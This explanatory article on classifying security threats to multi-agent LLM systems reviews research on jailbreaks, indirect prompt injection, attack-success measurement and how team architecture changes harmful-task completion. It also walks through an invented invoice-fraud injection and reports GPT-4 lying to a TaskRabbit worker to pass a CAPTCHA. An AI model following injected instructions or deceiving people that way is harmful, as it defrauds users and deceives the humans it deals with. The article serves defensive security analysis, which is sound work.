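# Classifying threats to multi-LLM systems: attacks on a single model and attacks between models

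## Systems of several language models and the two levels of threat

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Many products now use several LLMs for one job, with one dividing it up, others doing the parts, and perhaps another checking the result. This is usually called a multi-LLM system. More exactly, the term means two or more agents built on language models that work on a task by exchanging messages, sharing memory, delegating or deciding jointly.

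Outsiders can prompt each model in a multi-LLM system into misbehaving, just as they could if it worked alone. But the models also rely on one another, so a false claim or hidden instruction can pass from the model that first received it to one with more power to act on it. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call threats within one model intra-LLM and those between models inter-LLM.

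### The parts of a multi-LLM system

An agent is a language model that has its own role, instructions, context and sometimes tools, and that others can send messages to. Its context is the text it works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Its tools are the programs it may use, such as a search engine or a payment system. The orchestrator is the agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

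Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system of this kind. A lead agent takes the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents, each with its own context and its own part of the question. They search in parallel and report their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to create more. A separate citation agent then matches claims to sources. With the company's models of mid-2025, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test, though multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The most important step for security is when the subagents condense their findings, because the lead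 agent then works from summaries of pages that strangers wrote.

Routing is the choice of which agent or model gets each task, and it can be made by fixed rules or by a model. Shared memory is any store that more than one agent uses. Liu and colleagues list short-term buffers that hold a conversation, long-term stores in a vector database (which finds passages with similar meaning) and shared domain knowledge. An agent's entries remain after it finishes, and another agent may read them much later with no record of where they came from.

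A message protocol defines the format agents use to communicate with each other. Some systems use plain prose and others use structured records. Published standards now include the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a protocol preserves the sender's identity, the content's origin and the permission attached to it from one exchange to the next. A system can fail even if each exchange is correct on its own, for example when a summary omits the fact that a stranger wrote the original.

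Topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and a ring is a chain whose last agent connects back to the first. In a star, everything goes through a central agent, usually the orchestrator, and a tree repeats that arrangement on several levels. In a mesh, every agent can reach many or all of the others. Anthropic's system was a star when the company described it, since its subagents could not coordinate among themselves. Topology affects how far a bad message can travel and which agents it must pass through on the way. Because all traffic in a star goes through the centre, that is an obvious place to inspect messages, but an attacker who gains control of it can do serious damage to the system.

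Agents also differ in how they are meant to interact. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cooperative systems, whose members share a goal and divide the work, from competitive ones, whose members try to outdo or correct each other while the system picks the best answer. Real systems often mix the two, for instance by adding a critic to a cooperative team.

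Yang and colleagues define a multi-LLM system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. These participants may all run on the same model, which makes the term "multi-LLM" misleading. A program that samples several models and keeps the best answer does not qualify if it does this inside one participant. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition. One of their examples is Amazon's Bedrock service, where a router can send simple product searches to a light model and harder questions to a large one. It is doubtful that the stricter definition would include this example.

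"Inter-LLM" means between agents, even when they run on the same model. Two agents with different instructions, tools and documents in their contexts count as separate parties for security purposes, because one may have opened a poisoned document that the other never received.

### An invented example: the purchasing office

In a hypothetical purchasing office, five agents handle invoices. The orchestrator receives requests from staff and assigns the work. The document reader opens the invoices and contracts that suppliers send, and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The database agent looks up and updates the firm's records of orders and suppliers. The checker compares each invoice with the corresponding order. The payments agent is the only one that can transfer money.

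The topology is a star with the orchestrator in the middle, but all five agents can also read and write a shared case file for each order. For an invoice above 5,000 euros, the orchestrator asks the reader, the database agent and the checker whether to pay, and follows the majority. The reader and the checker run on the same model with different instructions, while the other three agents run on another model. Staff can also ask the reader about a document directly.

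On an ordinary day, a clerk asks the office to pay an invoice for printer paper. The reader reports 840 euros and an account number, the database agent finds a matching order, and the checker reports no discrepancy. The payments agent then makes the transfer at the orchestrator's request, without opening the invoice.

### Threats, attacks and prompt injection

A threat is a way a system could cause or suffer harm, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to bring about that harm. Many threats need no attacker. For example, if the reader records 840 euros as 8,400, the office loses money even though nobody intended it.

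NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it work incorrectly, obtain private information, or get around the restrictions on its use. The attacker may control the training data, the model itself, the queries, or resources such as web pages and documents that the model reads while running.

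A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no right to instruct the model. In the direct form, the user types the text, typically to override the application developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. NIST stresses that in indirect injection, unlike the direct form, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user.

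An attack is called a "jailbreak" because the model breaks a rule, and an "injection" because the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as sending an email. The two terms overlap, and writers often treat them as one.

NIST and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, both attribute prompt injection to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may follow it. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a command. That could be fixed because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A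 language model has no such separation inside it, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix and that designers should limit what the system can do, with safeguards in ordinary software outside the model.

In a multi-LLM system, it is also harder to tell who counts as the user. For the payments agent, the orchestrator is the user because it has the right to give orders. If the orchestrator's message includes text from a supplier, that text carries the orchestrator's authority, and its wording may not reveal where it came from.

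### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack's effectiveness as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. Readers can interpret this rate only if they know what counts as an attempt and what counts as reaching the goal, but many papers are vague about both.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against the same model. For each harmful request, the higher-scoring method drew 392 responses (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and selected the most promising one, while the other method drew only one. If each response independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^392. At *p* = 0.01 this is already about 0.98, so a method can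 score close to 1 even if 99% of its responses fail.

They then tested Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any jailbreak. They gave it a set of supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, fifty times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, with about as many tries, most jailbreaks had scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some clever attacks succeed largely because they are tried many times.

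The definition of the goal matters as much. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model outputs to eight automatic evaluators from the research literature. On the same 520 responses from Llama 3, one classifier counted 1.9 per cent as successful attacks and another 7.7 per cent, while a human annotator counted 5.0 per cent. The first classifier's figure was low largely because it missed cases of fake news and fake reviews. The second's was high because it flagged refusals as harmful answers, mostly refusals to help with bombs or weapons. With only one annotator, 5.0 per cent is a reference point rather than an established true rate, but a fourfold spread on the same responses is reason for caution when comparing rates across papers.

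Counting successful attacks is even harder when a system has several agents. Suppose a poisoned invoice gets the agent that reads it to repeat a false instruction, the orchestrator passes the instruction on, and the payments agent refuses to follow it. The attack has succeeded against two agents but failed against the system as a whole, so a paper could correctly count it either way when reporting a success rate.

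### The nine classes

Liu and colleagues set out four intra-LLM and five inter-LLM classes of security issue.

| Level | Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-LLM | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Crafted text gets a model past its safeguards, so that it produces harmful output. |
| Intra-LLM | Unpredictable abilities | A model proves to have a dangerous skill that its developers did not foresee. |
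| Intra-LLM | Data leakage | A model reveals private data from its training or from what users have told it. |
| Intra-LLM | Toxic or misaligned output | A model gives biased, offensive or false answers, even with no attacker present. |
| Inter-LLM | Expanded attack surface | Every added agent is another way in, and one compromised agent can affect its peers. |
| Inter-LLM | Over-permissive integration | An agent with access to sensitive systems sets off actions that nobody authorised. |
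| Inter-LLM | Insecure communication | Outsiders read messages between agents, alter them or pose as a trusted sender. |
| Inter-LLM | Consensus manipulation | A dishonest agent lies, votes falsely or colludes to swing a joint decision. |
| Inter-LLM | Cross-context leakage | Agents that each obey their own privacy rules together expose protected data. |

Liu and colleagues wrote for edge devices, such as cars, medical wearables and electricity meters, that run a model locally instead of in a distant data centre. This explains some of their emphasis. Edge models are often small or customised and may lack careful moderation, and the lightweight protocols between such devices often have no central way to check identity. A wrong answer from a model in a car can also cause a collision, which is why the survey treats the quality of answers as a security matter. The threat classes also apply to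 office software, but their relative importance may differ. Eavesdropping is probably less of a risk for a firm whose agents all run on its own servers than for a fleet of delivery drones.

The rows list different kinds of things. A jailbreak is a technique, data leakage is a result, and an expanded attack surface is a condition that makes other attacks easier, so one incident can belong in several rows. The contents of a row can also become outdated. As evidence of unpredictable abilities, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote working attack code for 87 per cent of the known software flaws tested, given only their official descriptions, but that ability would no longer be called unforeseen.

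Of all the classes, over-permissive integration fits its level least well. The survey illustrates it with a safety test in which GPT-4 got a human worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. This example involves no second agent. Excessive permissions are dangerous even with a single agent, and they become an inter-LLM threat when another agent can use them.

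### Changing the model or changing the connection

The level of a threat determines what a defender needs to repair. If the fault is in a model, the defender can, for example, give it further safety training, filter its input and output, or replace it. If the fault is in a connection, the defender can change who may send what to whom, what proof of origin a message must carry, or what one agent may do at another's request. For faults in connections, the survey proposes zero trust, a design in which the system checks every request regardless of who sends it.

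Different organisations are also often responsible for the two repairs. NIST points out that one organisation commonly trains a model while others deploy it and build applications on it. The purchasing office cannot retrain the model behind its document reader, but it can immediately change what its payments agent will accept.

Suppose a clerk in that office wants a forged quotation from a rival supplier, to make a friend's firm look cheap. The reader's rules forbid it to fabricate documents, so the clerk goes to it directly and gets it to comply by disguising the request as a training exercise. This is a jailbreak, which is an intra-LLM threat. The forged quotation would be just as useful to the clerk without the other four agents, and new rules about messages between agents would not prevent the attack. Preventing it requires changes to the reader itself, such as better training or a filter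 on what it writes.

Suppose a fraudster sends in a 3,000-euro invoice that imitates one from a regular supplier. It contains instructions, which a person would not notice, for any program reading it to report a new bank account as already confirmed. The reader agent includes this claim in its summary, the orchestrator forwards the account number as the office's own finding, and the payments agent transfers the money. If the agents were not linked, the attack would only produce a misleading summary on a clerk's screen, because the reader agent cannot make payments and the payments agent does not open invoices.

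A better-trained reader would catch some of these invoices. Ordinary software that let the payments agent pay only into accounts already on the supplier's record would stop the transfer whatever the summary contained, provided the database agent could not change that record based on an invoice. The fraudster used indirect prompt injection, which the table lists as intra-LLM, but the theft depended on the connections between agents. The name of a technique is therefore not enough to determine a threat's level, and the defender has to ask what the same attack would have achieved without those connections.

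## Deciding which level a threat belongs to

To decide whether a threat lies in one agent or between several, an analyst needs to map where an attacker can get in, what passes between the agents, and what each agent is allowed to do. The analyst also needs to run the attack twice, once with a connection between agents in place and once without it.

### Mapping the system

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page. A user-level attacker uses the ordinary user interface. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the memory store or the software that routes messages. The map has to record abilities as well as positions, because attackers in the same position can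 have different abilities. For example, one attacker who controls an agent may only be able to send misleading messages, while another can also rewrite shared memory.

In the purchasing office, the external attackers are suppliers, or anyone who can send a document that looks like a supplier's, and their text enters through the document reader. Clerks are potential user-level attackers, since they can send requests to the orchestrator or question the reader directly. If the firm rents its checker from another company, a dishonest employee there could be a member attacker. An administrator of the server that holds the case files could be an infrastructure attacker. These are only starting positions. If the reader follows instructions in an invoice, the outsider who wrote them temporarily has something close to a member's position.

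Several kinds of thing cross between the office's agents:

- **Messages** run between the orchestrator and each of the other four agents.
- **Stored state** sits in the shared case file and in the supplier records, which outlast any single order.
- **Authority** crosses when the orchestrator asks the payments agent for a transfer.
- **Votes** cross when the orchestrator polls three of the agents about a large invoice.

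The last part of the map is permissions. The dangerous ones are moving money, which only the payments agent can do, and changing a supplier's record, which only the database agent can do. The orchestrator can do neither directly, but it can request both, so an attacker who controls it has more or less all of the office's permissions.

The defender can now trace every route from an entry point to a dangerous permission. The obvious route runs from a supplier to the reader, then to the orchestrator and the payments agent. Another route avoids the orchestrator, since the reader can write to the case file and the payments agent can read it. The case file links every agent to every other, as a mesh would, even though the office looks like a star. A filter on the orchestrator's messages would therefore miss anything passed through the case file. The reader's and checker's votes are also linked,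 because both agents run on the same model. A document that fools one may well fool the other, and together they form a majority.

### Running the attack with and without the link

The relation-removal comparison runs the same attack with and without the link between agents to test whether the link changes the outcome. Everything else has to stay the same, including the models, the attacker's text, the number of attempts and the definition of success.

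A defender can remove a relation by cutting the link and leaving each agent as it was, or by merging the agents into one that has all their tools and permissions. These two methods can give opposite answers. In the case of the fraudster's 3,000-euro invoice, cutting the reader's links stops the theft, but the theft may still succeed if all five agents are merged, because the merged agent reads the invoice and can also pay it.

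Cutting the link shows that the theft needs it, so a repair there could stop the theft. Merging the agents shows whether dividing up the work made the firm less safe than a single agent would have been. Cutting is the right test for deciding a threat's level, because an intra-LLM threat would have the same effect if the agent worked alone with its existing role and tools. The defender also has to cut every route on the map. If the orchestrator's messages stop but the case file stays open, the payments agent may still find the false account number, and the defender may wrongly conclude that links do not matter.

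Yang and colleagues separate four roles that interaction can play in the result.

An **inherited** effect stays about the same when the link goes. The clerk's forged quotation is an example.

An **interaction-amplified** effect can happen without the link, but the link makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. Suppose an invoice causes the reader to misstate a delivery date. A reader working alone would mislead one clerk, but if it writes the date in the case file, every agent that later opens the order may repeat the mistake. Self-spreading prompts, which cause each agent to pass them on, are an extreme case.

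A **composition-induced** effect appears only when agents or steps combine. The theft through the 3,000-euro invoice belongs here.

A **structurally multi-agent** effect concerns something that exists only among several agents, such as a fair vote or the absence of collusion. The usual comparison doesn't work here because an office with one agent has no vote to rig. An attack on that agent would fail to rig one, and the defender would learn nothing from the failure. The defender has to keep the group and vary the relation among its agents instead. For example, the reader could vote dishonestly and then honestly on the same set of invoices, or it could remain dishonest while the office switches from a majority to a unanimous vote. In either case, the defender measures how often the office makes a payment it should have refused.

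An inherited effect is intra-LLM, and a composition-induced or structurally multi-agent effect is inter-LLM. An amplified effect has a part at each level.

Researchers often omit the comparison that would show which level a threat belongs to. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied inherited or amplified effects, for which a single-agent comparison makes sense, but only six ran one. The other 15 showed that an attack worked against a team, but not whether it would have worked as well against one agent. Thirty-six works, some of them also among the 21, studied effects with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation in question. For most of these attacks, then, a defender cannot tell from the success rate whether to repair the model or the link between models.

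### One agent against twelve kinds of team

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran the merged version of the comparison on a large scale. The attacker is a user who makes harmful requests, which they gave both to one agent with all the tools and to teams that divided the tools among their members. The requests came from three existing collections: 100 web browser tasks, including phishing and fraud; 44 desktop tasks, including harassment and forging identity documents; and 160 requests for malicious code. Each system also received ordinary tasks, to check that it still worked. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so any refusal had to come from the model's own training.

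There were 13 configurations, one of them the lone agent. In three of the teams, an orchestrator gave a single executor a general goal, a detailed plan or one step at a time. In three more, the orchestrator dispatched two, three or four specialists. Of the four browser specialists, for example, one could click, one could fill in forms, one could scroll and one could open pages. Two teams had four specialists and no orchestrator, arranged as a chain or a mesh. The last four were star or mesh teams whose agents could also see either their own earlier reasoning or the whole team's history.

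With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the percentage of harmful tasks that each configuration completed was as follows.

| Configuration | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
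| Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Star, four specialists, own reasoning visible | 32.0 | 21.2 | 13.6 |
| Star, four specialists, shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
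| Mesh, four specialists, own reasoning visible | 11.0 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists, shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

No arrangement was safest everywhere. In the browser, a single executor lowered the rate to 5 per cent, while four specialists raised it to 31 per cent. For code, every team did worse than the lone agent, and the chain did worst by far. Shared memory made little difference to the star in the browser. For code, it coincided with more harm in the star and less in the mesh.

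The researchers also recorded whether the system refused each request while planning, refused after starting work, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the task. The percentages for the lone agent and the star of four specialists follow.

| Tasks and system | Refused while planning | Refused later | Harmful action, unfinished | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, one agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
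| Browser, four specialists | 45.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| Code, one agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Code, four specialists | 25.6 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Desktop, one agent | 68.2 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| Desktop, four specialists | 63.6 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to how the team breaks up the request. A specialist starts with an empty context each time the orchestrator calls it, and receives only the latest instruction. A specialist that types the subject line of an email has no information showing that the email is part of a fraud. This explains well why the browser specialists almost never refused.

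That cannot be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator received the full request. At the planning stage, GPT-4o refused 75 per cent of the browser requests when working alone, but only 45 per cent as an orchestrator of four specialists and 94 per cent as an orchestrator with one executor and a general goal. The orchestrator's instructions necessarily changed with the team, and being told to direct specialists may have made the model more willing to comply. Separating this effect from that of dividing the work would require giving the lone agent similarly worded instructions.

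On the code tasks, planning refusals fell even further, but the specialists partly made up for this by refusing nearly a third of the requests themselves. They made up for less of it in the chain, where one agent designs the program, the next writes it, and two more review and test it. Planning refusals there fell to 8.1 per cent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that because this order resembles normal engineering work, a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time the later agents receive it.

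In the browser tests, the star of four specialists was more dangerous than the lone agent, but it also completed more of the harmless tasks (97.6 per cent against 92.9 per cent), so a firm that tested only for usefulness would have chosen it. The mesh had one of the lower rates of completed harm, at 7 per cent, but completed only 81 per cent of the harmless tasks.

### How much could be chance

With 100 tasks per configuration, some of the difference between 10 and 31 per cent could be luck. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true differences that would fit the data reasonably well. The observed difference is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

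√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.055.

The interval is 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or roughly 10 to 32 percentage points. The increase is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The formula treats the two groups of tasks as independent, but they were the same 100 tasks. Matching the results task by task would probably give a narrower interval.

The same calculation gives weaker support to the claim that a single executor makes the browser safer. The fall from 10 to 5 per cent has an interval from a 12-point decrease to a 2-point increase, so it may not be a real improvement. For code, the rise from 9.4 to 17.5 per cent with four specialists has an interval of about 1 to 16 points, and the rise to 42.5 per cent in the chain has an interval of 24 to 42 points.

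The desktop results are largely inconclusive. With 44 tasks, 4.5 per cent is two tasks and 9.1 per cent is four. The interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +15 points, and it is only approximate because the formula works poorly with such small counts. The highest desktop rate, 18.2 per cent, is eight tasks against the lone agent's two, but this is the largest difference in twelve comparisons with the lone agent, so luck could plausibly explain it. GPT-4o also completed only 2 per cent of the harmless desktop tasks alone and none in any team, so its incompetence at using a desktop may have prevented some of the harm.

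Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Language models scored the outcomes, and two researchers inspected the cases that an automatic check had flagged. The team later spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and corrected the 7 per cent of scores that were wrong. The unchecked logs may have a similar error rate. That rate is too low to explain the browser result, but high enough to make differences of two or three points meaningless.

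### The same teams with other models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models and found that the added risk from a team of specialists depended heavily on the model. With two specialists, completed harm rose from 9 to 40 per cent for Qwen3-VL, from 27 to 42 per cent for Llama 70B and from 1 to 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini never exceeded 5 per cent. GPT-5.4, the newest of the models, completed no harmful browser tasks alone and at most 3 per cent in any team. Its worst result on code was also low, at 1.2 per cent in the chain.

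GPT-5.4 looks less robust when partial harm counts. In the browser, the share of requests that led to some harmful action without completing the task rose from 3 to 25 per cent when an orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed five harmful tasks (11.4 per cent) when working alone, seven (15.9 per cent) with a single executor and three (6.8 per cent) with four specialists.

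A threat's level can therefore change with the model. The team of specialists clearly amplified misuse for GPT-4o in the browser but made almost no difference to completed harm for GPT-5.4. A defender who installs a new model has to run the comparison again, even if every message and permission stays the same.

The results also apply only to cases where the user asks for harm. Hagag and colleagues did not test poisoned memory, dishonest agents or instructions hidden in documents, so the fraudster's invoice needs its own test. Their systems also had no separate filters or monitors.

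### Testing whether the parts need each other

When an attack has several parts, a defender also needs to know whether each would do harm alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built their experiment around this question in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their attacker writes the user's request and has tampered with one agent's hidden instructions, as could happen if a third party supplies that agent. A phrase in the request and an addition to the hidden instructions each look harmless. Together they are meant to trigger bad behaviour, but only if the system sends the part of the request containing the phrase to the compromised agent.

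The researchers tested four conditions: neither part present, the phrase alone, the altered instructions alone, and both. They used three small open models in a star, a chain and a branching network without loops. Optimising the routing and the placement of the two parts raised the average success rate of the attack with both parts from 23 to 33 per cent of runs to 60 to 65 per cent, depending on the model. They describe activations in the other conditions as close to zero, which would make the effect composition-induced. Their detailed results do not fit this description very well, because the altered instructions alone seem to have worked in 40 or 50 per cent of runs in some of the chains. In those cases the phrase only strengthened an existing attack.

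The design also lacks a fifth condition, in which the compromised agent receives both the phrase and the altered instructions directly, with no other agents involved. Both parts act inside that one agent, so a user who sent it the phrase directly might get the same result. The four existing conditions can show that the attack requires both parts, but not that it requires multiple agents.

The success rates are hard to apply to real products for two other reasons. The routing was simulated, with an adjustable bias towards the compromised agent, and the attacker's optimisation set that bias even though the attacker has no control over routing in the stated threat model. Success meant that a particular marker appeared in the agent's output, which is easy to count but is not itself harmful.

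The method is still useful, and the purchasing office could adopt it. Suppose the defender suspects that a clause in a supplier's contract and a reference number on a later invoice could together cause a wrong payment. The defender would process the documents unaltered, then with only the contract altered, only the invoice altered, and both altered. In a final run, the reader would receive both altered documents with its links to the other models cut. If the wrong payment occurs only when both documents are altered and the links are in place, the threat is inter-LLM, and a filter that inspects each document separately will probably miss it.

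### Where the survey's own filing goes wrong

These comparisons also show problems in how Liu and colleagues assign their nine classes to levels. The survey lists jailbreaks and prompt injection as intra-LLM, yet its introduction describes injected output from one model becoming malicious input to others. Plain misuse by a user is the sort of threat the survey treats as belonging to one model, but for GPT-4o in the browser, it succeeded about three times as often against four specialists as against one agent.

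Conversely, the survey lists over-permissive integration as inter-LLM, but its CAPTCHA example has no link between models to cut, so the effect counts as intra-LLM. The survey's introduction also uses this incident as an example of an unforeseen ability, which is one of its intra-LLM classes.

The survey also lists leakage twice, but with good reason. A model that reproduces private training data would do so even on its own, and the model has to be changed to stop it. Cross-context leakage requires several agents, and preventing it means limiting what they can jointly reveal.

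Liu and colleagues' classification of defences is harder to justify. They divide defences into model-level and system-level mechanisms, and put strong identification and context-aware access control at the model level, even though both govern who may request what from whom. Yang and colleagues more sensibly treat authentication and authorisation as matters of interaction whenever trust or authority passes between agents. Liu and colleagues need not divide defences exactly as they divide threats, but a reader looking for protection against forged messages between agents would naturally look in their system-level chapter and could miss the most relevant methods.

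The comparison can be applied to an expanded attack surface only after someone names a particular attack. The nine classes are a useful checklist, but the level given for each is only a first guess.

### A rule for mixed cases

Some threats cannot be assigned to a single level, even after a good experiment. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to control simulated household robots that had to put food in a fridge. The attack was an instruction to break two objects, placed among the things one robot could observe. In the standard design, a single call to the model receives every robot's observations and returns an action for each. When only the first robot's observations contained the instruction, the second robot also took destructive actions in three of five runs. When each robot had its own call, the second robot did so in none of five, and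 the share of target objects that the team broke fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

Five runs per condition is very few. Even if the shared call made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group one time in twelve. But the second robot had also misbehaved in all five runs of an earlier batch with the shared call, and the combined result of eight in ten runs against none in five is much harder to attribute to luck.

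The separate calls stopped most of the spread, but the first robot still obeyed the text it had read itself. When the researchers put the text in both robots' observations, the second robot misbehaved in every run, even with its own call. A later version of the attack, which travelled through the robots' shared memory, got past the separation in one of five runs.

Merging gives a different result from cutting here. A robot working with no teammate broke 70 per cent of the target objects under the same kind of attack, and five runs are too few to distinguish that from the team's 90 or 50 per cent. The shared call did clearly change which robot did the damage. With it, the unattacked robot took an average of 3.4 destructive actions per run and the attacked one 0.8, so an investigator who looked only at their behaviour would have suspected the wrong robot.

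It is debatable whether these robots were separate agents, since an agent has its own context and the robots in the standard design shared one. Strictly speaking, the spread happened inside a single model call. When the definitions leave a case open, the best guide is the repair that works. Here, dividing the call into separate agents reduced the spread by changing what information each call received, without changing the model, so a defender would do better to classify the spread as inter-LLM.

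The procedure for any threat is then:

1. State the harm, the attacker's position and what counts as success. If one attack causes several harms, treat each separately.
2. Ask whether the harm could exist with only one agent. If it could not, file it as inter-LLM, and test it by keeping the group and varying the relation.
3. Otherwise, cut every route between the affected agent and the others, and repeat the attack under the same conditions. File the harm as intra-LLM if it stays the same and as inter-LLM if it disappears.
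4. If the harm shrinks but remains, make two entries. The part that remains needs a defence in the agent or on its inputs, and the part that the link added needs a defence on the link.
5. If there are too few runs to tell, make both entries anyway, and start with the defence that acts before the damage becomes irreversible.

Under this procedure, the fraudster's 3,000-euro invoice gets two entries, intra-LLM for the reader's false summary and inter-LLM for the theft. The office should deal with the theft first, by checking what the payments agent accepts, because a clerk can correct the summary but may never recover the money.

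## Threats inside a single model and the defences against them

In the attack using the fraudster's 3,000-euro invoice, the intra-LLM part is the reader's false summary. A reader model that ignored instructions inside invoices would never have written it. Developers have tried several ways to build such a model, but most of their defences did well in early tests and badly once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

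### Why models follow text they should only read

Software joins an agent's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools into one long sequence of tokens, with short markers that show where each part starts and its source. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only these markers separate a developer's instruction from a sentence in an email. Training teaches the model to treat text after some markers as instructions and text after others as material to read. Because this is only a learned tendency, an attacker can work against it by imitating a message from the developer, or by presenting a malicious action as a step that the user's task requires.

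Jailbreaks exploit a different conflict, between a model's initial training to write likely continuations and its later training to refuse certain requests. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) note in *LLM Self Defense* that a reply that begins by agreeing is likely to continue that way, so an attacker who gets the model to start by agreeing may get the full answer. Setting the request in fiction or claiming a good purpose can have a similar effect.

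Hofer and colleagues tested automated injections on agents with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a particular action, such as sending an email to the attacker. In the more effective method, one model wrote injections, another scored the agent's response from 1 to 10, and the search continued from the most promising attempts. This method succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5. They also report 30 per cent success against GPT-5 within four attempts, but four attempts at 5 per cent each could give at most 20 per cent, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. Injections developed on the small models did not work on GPT-5, but those developed on one set of tasks often worked on other tasks with the same model.

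An attack can also fail because the agent never reads the injected instructions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied which tool result contained the injection across 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini. Attack success fell from 60 per cent in the first result to 20 per cent in the second and zero in the fourth, mostly because the agent finished before reaching the injection. When the agent did reach the injection, it followed it in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third, but these are too few runs to show whether the model resisted later injections better. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first result would have stopped two thirds of the successful attacks, though an attacker who knew this would use the second result.

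### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

An output filter checks a model's response before anyone else receives it. Phute and colleagues proposed using a language model as the filter by asking it whether the response is harmful. They reported that this cut attack success to "virtually 0", and Liu and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey.

Phute and colleagues tested it on a small sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The filters caught 96 to 100 per cent of the harmful responses, but with a sample of 50, even a filter that misses about 6 per cent could get a perfect score. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42 per cent of its own harmless responses, including steps for opening a spreadsheet. This fell to 9 per cent when the question came after the text. The test included no responses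 written to fool the filter. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) criticises the earlier work for testing too few attacked inputs. It still found self-checking the strongest defence available at the time, but notes that attacks on it existed.

A fixed test measures how well a defence handles existing attacks. An adaptive test lets the attacker see what failed and try something else. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on agents that browse the web. Their collection has 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website that a commercial browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

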